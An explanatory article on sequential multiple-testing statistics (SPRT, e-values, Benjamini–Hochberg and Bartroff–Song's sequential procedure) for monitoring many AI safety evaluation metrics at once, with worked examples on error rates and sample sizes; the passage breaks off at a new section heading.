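# Monitoring many AI safety metrics at once: sequential control of false discoveries and missed failures

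## Many safety metrics, results that arrive over time, and the decision to stop

Sequential multiple testing is the branch of statistics for answering many yes-or-no questions at once while the data are still arriving. Each question has its own stream of observations. After each new batch of data, an analyst may settle some questions, stop collecting data on those and continue with the rest. The methods limit how often these decisions are wrong. The subject grew out of sequential tests of a single hypothesis, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, and the theory of testing many hypotheses, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg gave its present form in 1995 when they introduced the false discovery rate.

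Many of the early problems came from clinical trials. Bartroff and Song (2013), in *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates*, describe a trial that compared two diabetes therapies on 34 measurements of nerve function. They also describe the Women's Health Initiative, a very large prevention study whose researchers dropped their outcomes on hormone therapy and heart disease in 2002 and those on cancer in 2005, but kept following participants for dementia. An AI developer preparing a release similarly collects scored results on dozens of safety metrics at once, and would like to stop as soon as one metric shows a real failure, without raising false alarms or clearing a metric that is failing.

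### Safety testing in 2026

A system card is the document in which a developer publishes the tests it ran on a new model. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, on 1 September, and announced the model's successor on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The card shows roughly how many metrics a developer now monitors.

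Anthropic tested single harmful requests using prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt, the model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time (±0.73 points). Tests on longer conversations are much smaller. A new suite on covert influence campaigns has 160 conversations, ten for each of 16 scenarios. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately 60% of the time (±14 points). With a margin that wide, a large change in either direction could go undetected.

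The biggest exercise in the card is an automated audit of about 4,100 sessions, in which one AI model probed the model under test and another scored every transcript on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic lists twenty metrics under harmful behaviour and cooperation with misuse alone, including fraud, biological weapons uplift and acceptance of unverifiable authorisation. It reports each average with a 95% confidence interval. It describes no correction for the number of metrics, either there or in the results on harmful requests. If each of twenty intervals has a 95% chance of containing the true value, on average one of them will miss it.

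Other reports also discuss metrics one at a time. For example, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes its election-integrity results as slightly lower than the previous model's "but within the margin of error". That is reasonable for one comparison, but across dozens, chance alone will push some differences outside their margins, and some real regressions will fall within theirs. Some assessments involve far more metrics. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, based its assessment of Mythos 5.1's capacity for AI research partly on scores that Anthropic supplied for 212 benchmarks. Those scores measure capabilities rather than safety, but the same statistical problem applies.

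### Two sources of false alarms

Suppose a developer tests each metric at the 5% level, so that a metric with nothing wrong triggers an alarm one time in twenty. If the metrics are independent and all of them are fine, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% with twenty metrics and 92% with fifty (1 − 0.95^50). If the fifty tests were perfectly correlated, that chance would be only 5%, but all fifty alarms would occur together. The average number of false alarms across fifty metrics is 2.5 whether the tests are independent or perfectly correlated.

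Time is the other source. A p-value is the probability, if nothing is wrong, of data at least as extreme as those observed. An ordinary p-value has this meaning only for one look at a sample whose size the analyst fixed beforehand. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated a two-group study with no real effect and 100 looks at the data. Stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 produced a false positive in 37.6% of the simulated studies. A procedure built on e-values, which the pages below explain, produced one in 2.2%.

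Checking the p-value more often makes a false rejection more likely. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who checks it continuously will eventually reject a true null hypothesis with probability one. This happens because the standardised excess of failures, which is used to calculate the p-value, keeps fluctuating as data accumulate. Its highest peaks grow very slowly (like the square root of 2 log log n, for n observations), but they eventually pass any fixed threshold.

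The two sources of false alarms compound. If twenty independent metrics each carried the 37.6% risk from the simulation, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 99.99%. Developers also test repeatedly during training. Anthropic, for example, generally evaluates several snapshots of a model for dangerous capabilities before making a final judgement on the release candidate. The simulation does not apply directly to these tests because the model changes between them, but each extra test is another chance for noise to push a result past a threshold.

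### Errors on one metric and error rates across twenty

A small example makes the definitions concrete. A developer has twenty metrics, as many as the audit's list of harmful behaviours, and scores each test on each metric as a pass or a failure. A true failure rate of at most 1% is acceptable. A rate of 3% or more is unacceptable. (The real audit yields averages of severity scores, which Anthropic considers useful mainly for comparing models with each other, so both limits are inventions of the example.)

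For each metric, the null hypothesis is that the true failure rate is at most 1%, and the alternative is that it is at least 3%. Rejecting the null hypothesis means declaring that the metric has failed, and accepting it means clearing the metric. Bartroff and Song use the same form for a trial of AIDS treatments, where the null hypothesis puts the rate of an infection at or below a baseline and the alternative puts it at or above some higher rate. Both tests leave a gap between the hypotheses. Here, a metric with a true failure rate of 2% satisfies neither hypothesis, so neither decision about it counts as an error, and no guarantee covers it. Where to put the two limits is a judgement about safety, but a narrower gap requires more data.

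A type I error is declaring that a metric has failed when it is within its limit. A type II error is clearing a metric that is failing. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The warning covers more than sample size, but a small sample alone can cause a type II error. A metric with a true failure rate of 3% has a 22% chance of producing no failures in fifty tests.

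Suppose fourteen of the twenty metrics are within their limits, six are failing, and the developer has made the following decisions about all twenty.

| True state of the metric | Declared failing | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within its limit | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| Failing | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 15 | 20 |

Write V for the number of false declarations (here 1), R for all declarations (5), U for the failing metrics that the developer cleared (2) and S for all cleared metrics (15). Type I errors hit 1 of the 14 acceptable metrics, or 7%, and type II errors hit 2 of the 6 failing ones, or 33%. Three further measures describe the whole set of decisions, with P for probability and E for the average over imagined repetitions of the entire exercise:

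- familywise error rate = P(V ≥ 1)
- false discovery rate, FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)]
- false nondiscovery rate, FNR = E[U / max(S, 1)]

The maximum in each denominator makes the fraction zero when the denominator would otherwise be zero. In the table, V/R is 1/5, or 0.20, and U/S is 2/15, or 0.133. These fractions come from one run, whereas the rates are averages over runs. If the developer's method produced this table half the time and a table with no errors the other half, its familywise error rate would be 0.5, its FDR 0.10 and its FNR 0.067.

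FDR is a less strict measure of false alarms than the familywise error rate. One false declaration among twenty correct ones barely raises FDR, but the whole run counts as a failure under the familywise error rate. The two rates are equal when every metric is fine, because any declaration is then false and makes V/R equal 1.

"FNR" has two meanings in the literature. Bartroff and Song use it for the expected share of cleared metrics that are in fact failing, which is the definition above. Other writers use it for the share of failing metrics that the tester misses. In the table, Bartroff and Song's version gives 2/15 and the other gives 2/6. The difference can be much larger. Suppose one metric in twenty is failing and the developer clears them all without looking at any data. The share of cleared metrics that are failing is 1/20, which satisfies a bound of 0.10, but the developer has missed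 every failure. So a low FNR in Bartroff and Song's sense gives little assurance when failures are rare, unless the procedure also limits the type II error of each metric. From here on, FNR has Bartroff and Song's meaning.

The developer in the example wants an FDR of at most 0.05 and an FNR of at most 0.10.

### A fixed amount of data: the Benjamini–Hochberg rule

If the developer were willing to wait for a preset number of results on every metric, the standard tool would be the Benjamini–Hochberg rule. With K metrics and an FDR bound α, the developer sorts the metrics' p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank s at which the p-value is no greater than sα/K, and rejects the null hypotheses at that rank and all smaller ones. For twenty metrics and α = 0.05, the first five thresholds are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and 0.0125. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0004,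 0.0031, 0.0081, 0.0092 and 0.021, and all the others exceed 0.05. The fourth p-value is below its threshold and no later one is, so the developer declares four failures. These include the third metric, even though its p-value of 0.0081 is above its own threshold of 0.0075. The developer would have declared five failures by testing every metric at 5%, and only one by testing every metric at 0.0025, which is the Bonferroni correction for the familywise error rate.

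When the p-values are independent, the rule keeps the FDR at or below α. If they can depend on each other in any way, the bound is multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is about 3.6 for twenty metrics. The rule does not limit the FNR, and it assumes the data are examined only once. A developer who recomputed it after every new result and stopped at the first rejection would face the 37.6% problem again.

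### One metric over time: the sequential probability ratio test

Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) tests a single metric without a preset sample size. After each result, the tester divides the result's probability at a 3% failure rate by its probability at a 1% rate, then adds the natural logarithm of that ratio to a running total. A failure is three times as probable at 3% as at 1%, so it adds ln 3 ≈ 1.099. A pass has probability 0.97 at the 3% rate and 0.99 at the 1% rate, so it subtracts about 0.0204. One failure therefore offsets about 54 passes. The tester declares that the metric has failed when the total reaches an upper boundary, clears the metric when it reaches a lower one, and otherwise continues testing.

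Wald's approximate boundaries for a type I error rate of α and a type II error rate of β are log((1 − β)/α) and log(β/(1 − α)). With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, the boundaries are 2.89 and −2.25. The test accepts the metric after 111 passes in a row. It needs at least three failures to reject the metric, and three are enough if they come within the first 22 results. Because the boundaries are approximate, the true type I and type II error rates can reach 0.056 and 0.105 respectively, though not both at once.

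The test needs fewer results on average than a fixed-sample test with the same two error rates, which needs nearly 390. By Wald's formulas, which ignore how far the total overshoots a boundary, the test takes on average about 180 results when the true failure rate is 3% and about 216 when it is 1%. The saving is smaller when the true rate is between these two. At 1.8%, the total has no tendency to move either way, and the average is about 290.

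Running twenty of these tests side by side brings back the 64% chance of a false alarm, since each test has its own 5% chance. Bartroff and Song's sequential BH procedure handles this by basing the boundaries on the metrics' relative ranks, and it bounds both FDR and FNR.

### Evidence as winnings

E-values are another way to make evidence safe to look at repeatedly. An e-value is a nonnegative number, computed from data, whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. For example, it can be the money held by a bettor who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis that a metric's failure rate is at most 1%. Each failure triples the bettor's money, and each pass multiplies it by about 0.98 (exactly 0.97/0.99). If the true failure rate is 1%, the expected multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99), which is exactly 1, so the game is fair. Below 1%, the bettor loses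 money on average. At 3%, the money grows by about 4% per result on average. A large fortune is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis, because it would be unlikely if the game were fair or unfavorable. After 100 passes and five failures, the bettor has $31.57. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity whose average is at most 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20.

These multipliers are the likelihood ratios whose logarithms the SPRT adds at each step. Zhou and colleagues present the likelihood ratio as the simplest of their betting schemes for auditing AI systems.

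An e-value describes the bettor's winnings at one moment. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is an e-value at every stopping time, meaning any moment the tester chooses to stop using only what has happened so far. For example, the tester can stop at the third failure, but not just before the next failure, because that requires knowing the future. The bettor's money is an e-process because no rule for when to stop betting makes a fair game favourable.

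If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the tester watches. This is Ville's inequality. The proof has the bettor leave when the money first reaches 1/α. That moment is a stopping time, so the expected winnings then are at most 1, and Markov's inequality gives the bound. With α = 0.05 the threshold is $20, or 2.996 on the SPRT's logarithmic scale, slightly stricter than Wald's 2.89. Three failures now cross the threshold only if they occur within the first 17 results, compared with 22 for the SPRT.

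Protection against any stopping rule makes the e-value procedure conservative. In Patra and Jha's simulation it used only 2.2 percentage points of the 5% it was allowed, and that slack usually means slower detection of real failures. The bettor's fortune also can never clear a metric, because a low balance may mean either that the metric is fine or that there are too few results to tell. To clear a metric, the developer has to place a separate bet against the claim that its failure rate is 3% or more. Each pass multiplies the money in that bet by about 1.02, and each failure divides it by three. Reaching $10 is enough to clear the metric with a 10% error, which takes 113 passes if there are no failures.

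### Dependence between streams and within them

Safety metrics are seldom independent. The audit's design creates dependence between streams, meaning that results on different metrics move together, because the judge scores each transcript on every dimension that could apply. A single conversation in which the model helps with a fraud might raise the scores for fraud, cooperation with misuse and misaligned behaviour. Bartroff and Song's method doesn't require a description of how the streams are related, only that the test on each stream keeps its own type I and type II errors within set limits. Under arbitrary dependence, its error bounds are looser by a logarithmic factor. The e-BH procedure, which applies the Benjamini–Hochberg rule to e-values, bounds the FDR under any dependence without that factor.

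Streams can also affect each other through the decision to stop. If a developer halts testing on one metric because another looks bad, the decision depends on more than the first metric's history. Statisticians call the record of information available at each moment a filtration, which is local if it covers one stream and global if it covers all of them. An e-process that is valid at every stopping time based on its local filtration may not be valid at stopping times based on the global one.

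Dependence within a stream means that successive results on the same metric resemble each other. Methods that tolerate any relation between streams offer no protection here, because the error arises earlier, in the test for the single metric. Suppose a suite, like the one on influence campaigns, has ten conversations from each scenario, and one scenario in a hundred makes the model fail in all ten while the rest never do. The average failure rate is 1%, so the null hypothesis is true. But after the first failure in a bad scenario, the remaining conversations are certain to fail, so a bet that triples the bettor's money on every failure is no longer fair. Ten failures in a row multiply that money by 59,049. The chance of a false alarm is 15% after sixteen scenarios and 33% after forty, although the test is supposed to limit it to 5%. Keeping one conversation per scenario would restore the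 limit if the scenarios are independent of each other, but would leave the developer with sixteen results instead of 160.

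## The sequential Benjamini–Hochberg procedure applied to twenty metrics

The Benjamini–Hochberg rule makes it easier to declare a metric failing when more of the other metrics also look bad. Bartroff and Song extend this idea to data that are still arriving. The developer runs a sequential test on each metric, and when each test ends depends on how many metrics the developer has already declared failing or cleared, and how many others are about to be.

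### Twenty pairs of boundaries

Where an ordinary SPRT has one pair of boundaries, each of the K = 20 metrics here has twenty, in the order

A₁ ≤ A₂ ≤ … ≤ A₂₀ ≤ B₂₀ ≤ … ≤ B₂ ≤ B₁.

B₁ is the hardest boundary to reach for declaring a failure and A₁ the hardest for clearing a metric. The procedure needs the test on each metric, taken alone, to meet two conditions for every s from 1 to K:

- if the metric is within its limit, its running total has a chance of at most sα/K of reaching Bₛ before it falls to A₁;
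- if the metric is failing, its running total has a chance of at most sβ/K of falling to Aₛ before it reaches B₁.

These are ordinary type I and type II error limits, and neither involves the other metrics. Every Bₛ is paired with A₁, even though the developer will often be using a less extreme lower boundary at the time. Bartroff (2014), in *Multiple Hypothesis Tests Controlling Generalized Error Rates for Sequential Data*, explains that the lower boundary in use depends on what has happened on the other metrics, so it is unknown in advance. A₁ is the lowest of these boundaries and gives the total the most room to fall and still reach Bₛ later, so an error limit that holds with A₁ also holds with any other lower boundary.

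For pass/fail data, Bartroff and Song give boundaries in closed form:

- Aₛ = log(sβ / ((1 − αₛ)K)), where αₛ = α(K − sβ) / (K(K − β))
- Bₛ = log((1 − βₛ)K / (sα)), where βₛ = β(K − sα) / (K(K − α))

These are Wald's boundaries with sα/K and sβ/K in place of α and β, plus small corrections that let a single A₁ work with all twenty upper boundaries. For continuous measurements, each boundary also moves inwards by 0.583, because a total that moves in small steps overshoots less. With α = 0.05, β = 0.10, and the limits of 1% and 3% from the running example, the boundaries are as follows.

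| s | Upper boundary Bₛ | Failures in 90 prompts that reach it | Lower boundary Aₛ | Passes in a row that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.99 | 7 | −5.30 | 260 |
| 2 | 5.29 | 7 | −4.60 | 226 |
| 5 | 4.38 | 6 | −3.69 | 181 |
| 10 | 3.68 | 5 | −2.99 | 147 |
| 20 | 2.99 | 5 | −2.30 | 113 |

The last column is the boundary divided by 0.0204 (the amount each pass subtracts), rounded up. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the same calculation as a general formula for monitoring rare events.

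Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, explain that the true errors under Wald's approximation can be as large as α/(1 − β) and β/(1 − α). The excess shrinks as the limits get stricter. In the running example, it is at most half a percent of each type I limit and a quarter of a percent of each type II limit. A developer can remove the excess by using log(K/(sα)) and log(sβ/K) as the boundaries, which moves them by 0.005 or less here and changes none of the counts in the table.

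### How the sampling proceeds

The developer tests all the undecided metrics in step, one prompt at a time, until at least one qualifies for a decision. Let r be the number of failures declared so far and a the number of metrics cleared. To declare failures, the developer finds the largest m for which at least m undecided metrics have totals at or above B with index r + m, and declares the m highest. To clear metrics, the developer finds the largest m for which the m lowest totals are all at or below A with index a + m, and clears those. Testing continues on the remaining metrics, with r and a updated, until every metric has a decision. The two rules can never pick the same metric, because every upper boundary lies above every lower one.

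Like the original Benjamini–Hochberg rule, this is a step-up rule. The developer looks for the largest group of metrics that qualifies together, even if smaller groups don't. Suppose that after 99 prompts the developer has declared nothing, three metrics have six failures each and a fourth has five. The first three each have a total of 4.69. To qualify, one metric alone would need 5.99, two together would need 5.29 each and three would need 4.89 each, so no group qualifies. On the 100th prompt, the fourth metric records its sixth failure and the other three record none. All four now have totals of 4.67, which is above B₄ = 4.60, so the developer declares all four. A fifth metric would then need only 4.38.

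If only one metric is failing, it has to reach 5.99, which takes six failures within the first 35 prompts or seven within the first 90. If all twenty are failing, each has to reach only 2.99, and three failures each within the first 17 prompts are enough. A drawback is that padding the test plan with metrics that everyone expects to fail would lower the threshold for all the others without breaking the FDR bound.

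The description above compares totals directly, which works because all twenty metrics in the example have the same boundaries. Real metrics may have different limits, or scores on a scale instead of passes and failures. Bartroff and Song therefore convert each total to a common scale before ranking. Their standardising function sends Bₛ to K − s + 1 and Aₛ to −(K − s + 1), and is linear between those points. With twenty metrics, B₁ becomes 20, B₂₀ becomes 1, A₂₀ becomes −1 and A₁ becomes −20. The total of 4.67 from the example lies a quarter of the way from B₄ to B₃, so it becomes 17.25. A metric with a different test and different boundaries would also score 17.25 if its total were a quarter of the way from its own B₄ to its own B₃.

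A simpler approach is to run each sequential test to its end, compute a p-value for each metric, and apply the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg rule once. Bartroff finds this inefficient in general because the individual tests stop without regard to the error rate that matters. The approach also gives no general limit on type II errors.

### Why sequential sampling can bound both errors

A test on a fixed number of results has one threshold. Raising it makes false alarms rarer and missed failures more common. Reducing both requires more results, and the developer has to decide how many before seeing any. For pass/fail data with fixed limits, this is possible but wasteful. A metric that fails alone must meet the limits for s = 1, which are a type I error of 0.0025 and a type II error of 0.005, and a fixed sample needs about 1,300 prompts to meet both. A smaller sample would be enough if many metrics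 were failing, but the developer doesn't know beforehand whether they are.

Bartroff and Song cite George Dantzig's 1940 result that when the size of the noise in a measurement is unknown, no test with a fixed sample size can guarantee a given chance of detecting a given shift. Charles Stein showed in 1945 that a two-stage test can provide this guarantee by using the early data to decide how much more to collect.

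A sequential test has two boundaries, and the developer can place each according to its own error limit. Moving both outwards reduces both errors but lengthens the wait in unclear cases. The gap between failure rates of 1% and 3% makes an FNR guarantee possible. If the alternative were "any failure rate above 1%", it would include rates so close to 1% that no test could limit the type II error for all of them.

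### The guarantee for independent metrics

Let K₀ be the number of metrics within their limits and K₁ the number that are failing. Bartroff and Song's main theorem for independent streams says that

- FDR ≤ (K₀/K)α
- FNR ≤ (K₁/K)β.

With fourteen acceptable metrics and six failing ones, the bounds are 0.035 and 0.03, comfortably inside the 0.05 and 0.10 that the developer asked for. (Under arbitrary dependence, both bounds grow by the same factor of about 3.6 as for the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg rule.)

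The proof follows one acceptable metric at a time. Suppose the developer ends with s declarations in total and this metric is among them. Its total must have reached Bₛ, because the boundary in force when the developer declared it had an index of at most s. It also can't have touched A₁ earlier, because the developer would have cleared it on the spot. By the type I condition, this combination has probability at most sα/K. In a run with s declarations, one false declaration adds 1/s to the fraction V/R. So the metric's contribution to the FDR is at most the sum over s of

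(1/s) × (sα/K) × P(the other metrics bring the number of declarations to s),

provided that what happens on the other metrics is independent of this one. The factor s cancels. The remaining probabilities add up to 1, since the run ends with some number of declarations, and each acceptable metric contributes at most α/K. Adding the K₀ contributions gives the bound. The argument for FNR is the same with the roles reversed.

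The theorem as stated assumes only that the acceptable metrics are independent, but the multiplication step also requires each acceptable metric to be independent of the failing ones, since they too affect the number of declarations. The step also has a small gap, because when a metric crosses its boundary can change what happens to the others. A contrived example with two independent metrics shows this. The acceptable metric either touches B₂ at the 50th prompt only, with probability α/2, or jumps past B₁ at the 80th, also with probability α/2. The failing metric crosses B₁ immediately, except that with probability β/2 it sits between B₂ and B₁ at the 50th prompt and drops below A₁ at the 70th. All the error conditions hold, yet the FDR is (α/2)(1 + β/4), which exceeds the theorem's bound of α/2. With the developer's limits, that is 0.0256 against 0.025. "At most 0.05" is therefore best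 read as very nearly exact, though an excess of this size hardly matters in practice, and the looser bound for dependent metrics does not rely on the step.

For safety work, the error limits on individual metrics may matter more than the FNR bound. Whatever happens to the other metrics, the developer can clear a metric only if its total has fallen to A₂₀ or below without first reaching B₁, so the type II condition for s = 20 gives every failing metric at most a 10% chance of being cleared. This limit holds under any dependence between metrics, and it rules out clearing everything, which a low FNR alone would permit. If one metric in twenty is failing, the theorem bounds the FNR at 0.005. But after the developer has cleared the nineteen good metrics, the failing metric's total needs to fall only to −2.30, and its chance of being cleared can be close to 10%.

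All of this assumes that the test on each metric has its stated error rates. The boundary formulas give those rates only if the results within a stream are independent.

### How many prompts the twenty metrics take

If no metric shows a failure, the developer can clear all twenty after 113 prompts each. If only one metric has a clean record and all the others are still in doubt, the developer can't clear it until the 260th prompt. Clean runs are common only when the true failure rate is far below the limit. A metric with a true failure rate of 0.1% has an 89% chance of passing 113 prompts in a row, compared with 32% for a metric with a rate of 1%. A single failure delays clearance by 55 prompts.

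The average number of prompts depends on how the other metrics turn out, but two extremes enclose it. No metric can get a decision before its total leaves the interval from A₂₀ to B₂₀, and none stays undecided after leaving the interval from A₁ to B₁. Wald's formulas, which ignore overshoot, give these averages:

| True failure rate | Easiest boundaries (A₂₀, B₂₀) | Hardest boundaries (A₁, B₁) |
|---|---|---|
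| 1% | 223 | 571 |
| about 1.8% | 307 | 1,414 |
| 3% | 189 | 451 |

Overshoot adds about 30 prompts to the averages at a true rate of 3%, because each failure moves the total by 1.1 and usually carries it well past the boundary. A metric whose true rate lies between the two hypotheses (the middle row) can use by far the most data, although no error guarantee covers it. At a true rate of 0.1%, even the hardest boundary to reach takes only about 275 prompts on average.

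In the earlier case, fourteen metrics are acceptable at 1% and six are failing at 3%. For the developer to get every decision right, the test statistics for the acceptable metrics must fall at least to A₁₄ = −2.66, and those for the failing metrics must rise at least to B₆ = 4.19. At their average speeds, this takes about 290 prompts for each acceptable metric and 320 for each failing one, or roughly 6,000 prompts for all twenty. That is cheap for short harmful requests but may not be for long agentic tasks. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for regression tests on AI agents, puts the cost of a complex run on a frontier model at $5 to $15, so 6,000 runs would cost $30,000 to $90,000. Bhardwaj also reports that an SPRT cut the number of trials by 78% in each of three test scenarios, but those were separate tests, without the extra data that a joint guarantee over many metrics requires.

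Most of the 6,000 prompts go to metrics with nothing wrong, so clearing those metrics early matters a great deal. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026) similarly argues that in online experiments, where 70–90% of the features that major platforms ship show no significant benefit, ending hopeless tests early may save more capacity than ending successful ones early.

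A developer gets these savings only if each metric has its own prompts. In Anthropic's automated audit, each transcript supplies data on many metrics, so a developer who drops one metric still has to run the next session for the others. The slowest metric then determines how many sessions are needed. An acceptable metric that takes 290 prompts on average has a standard deviation of roughly 200, and the slowest of twenty will take much longer than the average. Roy, De and Bhandari (2023), in *Large-scale adaptive multiple testing for sequential data*, write that separate stopping suits cases where running each data stream is expensive, and that a common stopping time suits cases where each new unit supplies data on all the streams.

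*Asymptotically optimal sequential FDR and pFDR control* (He and Bartroff, 2019) studies a "gap rule" for stopping all metrics at the same time. The developer must know how many metrics are failing, which is rarely possible before testing. If six are failing, testing stops when the sixth-highest total is far enough above the seventh. In the running example the required gap is 7.43, and the leading term of the paper's formula gives about 330 prompts. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out the time lost to random fluctuations. *Sequential Multiple Testing* (Liu and Song, 2026) shows, in an example with twenty streams, that such estimates fall further below the true minimum as the error limits tighten.

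### What the simulations found

Bartroff and Song compared their procedure with the fixed-sample Benjamini–Hochberg rule on 2, 5, 10 and 20 independent streams of successes and failures. For each stream, the null hypothesis was a success rate of at most 0.4 and the alternative was a rate of at least 0.6. The FDR limit was 0.05 and the FNR limit was 0.20. They report 100,000 simulated runs for each setting. The fixed-sample rule doesn't limit the FNR, so they adjusted its sample size until its FNR roughly matched that of the sequential procedure. This favours the fixed-sample rule, since nobody could make that adjustment without knowing which hypotheses were true. The results for twenty streams follow, with the theorem's bounds in brackets.

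| True null hypotheses | FDR | FNR | Observations, sequential | Observations, fixed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.023 (0.05) | 0 (0) | 703 | 1,650 | 57% |
| 16 | 0.018 (0.04) | 0.019 (0.04) | 764 | 1,760 | 57% |
| 10 | 0.011 (0.025) | 0.049 (0.10) | 892 | 1,640 | 46% |
| 4 | 0.005 (0.01) | 0.085 (0.16) | 965 | 1,700 | 43% |

Across all the comparisons, the saving ranged from 40% to 57%. It tended to be larger with more streams and with more true null hypotheses, which is the usual situation in safety testing. Ten streams with a true rate of 0.5, in the middle of the gap, took 641 observations in total, still fewer than the 760 to 770 that the fixed-sample rule used in its easier cases.

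These figures are less precise than 100,000 runs should make them. When all twenty null hypotheses are true, V/R is either 0 or 1 in each run, so an FDR of 0.023 would have a standard error of about 0.0005. The published standard error is 0.0023, which is what about 4,000 runs would produce. The savings are far too large for this imprecision to matter, but small differences between the error rates deserve little weight.

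A second set of simulations used two, four or six streams of normally distributed measurements, with correlations between streams as strong as 0.8 and −0.8. The savings were between 36% and 57%, and the error rates stayed within the bounds for independent streams in every setting. These results are encouraging for correlated streams, but they cover only a few small designs, and the measurements within each stream were still independent.

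In most rows the procedure made less than half the errors the theorem allows. Roy and colleagues argue that methods with fixed boundaries become more conservative as the number of hypotheses grows, and so collect more data than they need. Their alternative uses the probability that each null hypothesis is true, given the data so far. It puts as many hypotheses on the reject list as it can while keeping the average of their probabilities below α, builds the accept list in the same way, and stops when the two lists cover every hypothesis. The practical version has to estimate these probabilities from the data, and its guarantee holds only as the number of hypotheses tends to infinity. That is reasonable with thousands of genes, but twenty metrics on different subjects provide little information for estimating the probabilities.

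None of the simulations involved rare failures, so their observation counts do not apply to metrics that rarely fail. The sample size depends on the Kullback–Leibler information, which is the average amount by which one result moves the log-likelihood ratio toward the true hypothesis. With rates of 0.4 and 0.6, it is 0.081 per observation under either hypothesis. With rates of 1% and 3%, it is 0.0092 when the metric is acceptable and 0.0132 when it is failing, so the same evidence takes six to nine times as many prompts. The sequential procedure needed about 38 observations per stream in the setting with sixteen true null hypotheses. A safety metric with a 3% failure rate has a 31% chance of showing no failures in 38 prompts.

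The steps are also unequal in size when failures are rare. A success and a failure move the total equally far in opposite directions when testing 0.4 against 0.6, but when testing 1% against 3%, one failure moves it further than 53 passes combined. These large upward jumps make overshoot more important, and by a standard approximation they reduce the true chance of a false alarm on a single metric to about 70% of its nominal value. The percentage saved might well be similar for rare failures, but these simulations can't establish that.

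### Declaring failures without clearing metrics

A developer may not need to clear any metric early, and may want to keep watching each one until it looks bad. Bartroff and Song offer a "rejective" version of the procedure for this, which drops all the lower boundaries. It requires only that an acceptable metric's total have probability at most sα/K of reaching Bₛ before testing ends. By Ville's inequality, setting Bₛ to log(K/(sα)) meets this condition for any length of test, so the threshold is again 5.99 for rejecting a lone metric and 3.00 for rejecting all twenty together. The step-up rule for declaring failures and the theorem's FDR bound stay the same. When testing ends, the procedure accepts every metric it has not rejected, with no limit on the FNR.

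For metrics with more complicated scores, the developer can find all the boundaries from one set of simulated streams. The developer records the highest value the test statistic reaches in each stream, then sets Bₛ so that a share sα/K of the streams exceed it.

Fischer and Ramdas describe a way to speed up tests of this kind. Suppose a bettor has $10 and needs $20 to reject the null hypothesis. If a failure then triples the money, the bettor ends with $30, which is $10 more than needed. Their "boosting" method cuts off such excess in advance and uses its value to pay slightly more on earlier bets, so that the game remains fair. The improved test never stops later than the original and sometimes stops sooner. But the size of the boost depends on the target, so a developer with twenty upper boundaries would need a separate boosted total for each.

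With a limit of 1,300 prompts per metric, the rejective version would use about 18,000 prompts on fourteen acceptable metrics, compared with about 4,000 when the developer can clear metrics before they reach the limit.

### A cap on the number of prompts

Every real test has a maximum length, and that limit puts the FNR guarantee at risk. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* explains why even a well-designed stopping rule can't remove this risk.

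The 2026 paper points out that a tester could always wait until the cap and then make the same rejections from the data that an early-stopping rule would have made. So no early-stopping rule can detect more by the cap than the best fixed-sample test of that length, and the only benefit of stopping early is that it saves observations.

In the running example, a fixed sample needs about 1,300 prompts to meet the strictest pair of error limits, so no sequential test with a shorter cap can meet them either. Bartroff and Song advise checking the s = 1 condition first. If it can be met under the cap, the developer can use the full procedure and keep both guarantees. If not, the developer can use the rejective version with its FDR bound, or accept a higher β.

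The loss can be severe. Suppose the cap is 160 prompts, the size of Anthropic's suite on influence campaigns, and that the results are independent. One metric has a true failure rate of 3% and the other nineteen are fine. To be declared failing on its own, that metric would need seven failures in the first 90 prompts, eight in the first 145 or nine in all 160, but the expected number in 160 is only 4.8. The chance of this is about 8%, so the rejective procedure would accept the failing metric about 92% of the time, and its FDR bound would still hold. A developer in this position would do better to report the undecided metrics as undecided. Bhardwaj's framework has an "inconclusive" verdict for such cases, alongside pass and fail.

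A developer who can look at the data only a few times can instead use the procedure in *Group sequential BH and its adaptive versions controlling the FDR* (Sarkar, Chen and colleagues, 2019). It divides α among a fixed number of looks and applies a Benjamini–Hochberg rule at each, counting earlier rejections towards the ranks. With four equally spaced looks and α = 0.05, one schedule in the paper uses 0.0179, 0.0131, 0.0104 and 0.0086. The FDR stays below (K₀/K)α even under a specific form of positive dependence between metrics, which includes normally distributed test statistics with no negative correlations. But this procedure, too, stops early only to reject, and Sarkar and colleagues measured its FNR in simulations without proving a limit on it.

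## A release test halted at the first failure

A developer deciding whether to release a model may not need a decision on all twenty metrics, because one real failure is enough to block the release. The developer could therefore stop all testing as soon as the sequential BH procedure declares one metric failing. However, Bartroff and Song proved their error bounds for a procedure that runs until every metric has a decision, and halting at the first declared failure changes how much assurance those bounds provide.

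### The first declaration

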